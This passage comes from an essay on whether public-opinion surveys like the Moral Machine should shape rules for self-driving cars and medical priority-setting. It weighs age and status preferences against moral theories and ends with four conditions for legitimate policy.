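A utilitarian might sometimes favour people of higher status, such as a surgeon who would go on to save others. The Moral Machine researchers mention in Behavioral Scientist that some people would give such a patient priority for scarce treatment. Rich people also tend to live longer than poor people, so saving them may save more years of life. But a car can't tell from someone's clothes how useful she is or how long she will live, and it would be frightening to live in a society where poor people knew that cars would aim at them. A utilitarian therefore has good reasons to reject a general rule of favouring people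 by status, though those reasons depend on facts in a way that the Kantian's don't.

| Test | Sparing the young | Sparing people of high status |
|---|---|---|
| Does the preference survive rewording? | Not reliably | No |
| Utilitarianism | Supports it if the younger person would live longer | Rejects a general rule, with possible exceptions |
| Contractualism (simplified) | Supports it, at least for large age gaps | Rejects it |
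| Kantian ethics | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Result | Needs more research and deliberation | Drop it |

The method therefore treats the two preferences differently because serious theories can explain why someone's age might matter, but almost none can explain why her job should. The popularity of each preference has little to do with the difference in treatment.

### Prejudice, experts and the choice of principles

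A method that starts from common opinion might repeat common prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues reply that their method has two filters, the screening and the comparison with moral theories. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* similarly holds that public values are relevant but not decisive, and notes that support for racist or sexist policies has little or no bearing on whether they are justified. A later paper, *Justice After Identity* (2026), agrees that a discriminatory policy's popularity would not establish its justice, and calls for a procedure to evaluate preferences.

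The filters remove prejudices that officials already recognise, but preferences about disability are harder to classify. In surveys that Savulescu and colleagues cite, people always favoured saving a person without a disability, even when the other person's disability was mild. Some philosophers see this as prejudice that should be screened out at the start. Others think that some disabilities make a life go worse, in which case the preference would pass to the next stage. To screen the answers, officials would first have to decide the question they were consulting the public about. Savulescu and colleagues ask for better evidence on disability and well-being, which would help but may not end the dispute.

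Harris would rather leave such questions to moral theory. But theories rest partly on intuitions about cases, usually those of a few philosophers, and Savulescu and colleagues warn against replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Paulo and colleagues cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the effects of wording and question order on moral judgments. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that the public may judge cases better than philosophers in one respect, because ordinary people have no theory to protect.

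This is a good reply to anyone who thinks philosophers' gut reactions are special. It doesn't show that the public's are sound, since both groups may be unreliable. Philosophers also publish their reasons, so others can find mistakes in them, whereas a survey answer usually comes with no reasons.

A deeper problem is that whoever picks the principles may settle the outcome. Two of the three theories favour the young, but the contractualist argument above relies on multiplying years by probabilities, exactly as a utilitarian would. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend utilitarianism, and Rawls rejected it. Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite a study in which people who imagined not knowing who they would be often made utilitarian choices. The two theories may therefore be little more than one theory counted twice, and adding Harris's egalitarianism could reverse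 the majority.

Savulescu discusses the view, which he finds in Ronald Dworkin's work, that death is worst for people who have invested a great deal in their lives and not yet seen the results. This view gives the most weight to people in their thirties or forties and less to infants. Yet Paulo and colleagues report that a baby was among the characters Moral Machine visitors spared most often. Officials could use the same survey to support priority for infants or for adults in mid-career, depending on which principle they consulted.

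Savulescu concedes that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way. He proposes being open about the choices. During the pandemic, he and a colleague set out a procedure for allocating ventilators as a series of visible steps, so that anyone who disagreed could see which value to challenge. The first step was to save the most people. If ten patients have a 20 percent chance of survival and another ten have an 80 percent chance, treating the second group saves eight people on average instead of two. Savulescu chose this step because it was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine and seemed the least controversial. He says that they did not try to bring theories and public values into line, so the procedure wasn't a full test of the method.

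A fuller test comes from medical trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* describes how Grimwade and colleagues surveyed experts in such trials and British citizens. As the paper summarizes it, the method gives extra weight to judgments that the public and the experts share. This makes it harder for either group's peculiarities to decide the result, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing the theories.

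In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* (2026), Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu defend the method as democratic by comparing it with a referendum on whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their treatment. They argue that a referendum gives a crude yes or no, while their method can record people's reasons and conditions, screen out prejudice and accommodate disagreement, and can therefore give a policy stronger "substantive" legitimacy.

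Savulescu and colleagues are right that a yes-or-no vote can leave out important distinctions. Many people might hold smokers responsible but not those who took up smoking as children. But in a referendum, unlike in their method, every vote counts equally and no official can screen one out. Savulescu and colleagues seem to accept this, since they leave the final decision on their recommendations to the people through the democratic process.

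### Conditions most of them could accept

These writers disagree about why opinion matters, but most of them could accept a policy that relied partly on public opinion if it met four conditions:

1. **The rule respects basic rights.** Kochupillai and colleagues insist on this, Paulo and colleagues treat constitutional rights as a limit on majorities, and Savulescu and colleagues would reject a preference for one's own ethnic group at any level of support.
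2. **The opinion is stable and belongs to the right people.** It should survive a change of wording and come from a fair sample of those who will live under the rule. The Moral Machine authors ask for local, representative surveys for this reason.
3. **Someone can defend the rule without mentioning its popularity.** Harris, Lazar and Klein, and Savulescu all require reasons.
4. **An accountable body adopts the rule and explains it.** Voters can then remove the people responsible, or press them to change it.

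Good reasons often support several rules, and surveys can then help officials choose among them. Harris might object that a rule with good reasons behind it doesn't need a poll, which is sometimes true. But suppose that a car which leaves cyclists more room protects them better and slows down everyone behind it. Officials are unlikely to be able to tell from moral theory whether, beyond some minimum, the gap should be 1.5 metres or 2. They still have to choose a figure, and it is sensible to consider what cyclists, drivers and bus passengers think after hearing the trade-off explained.

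A rule that spared people of high status would fail the first three conditions. There are defensible reasons for a rule that spared the young, but so far it fails the second condition because support for it depends too much on the question asked. In Germany it would also fail the first condition, at least under the ethics commission's and the government's reading of the constitution.
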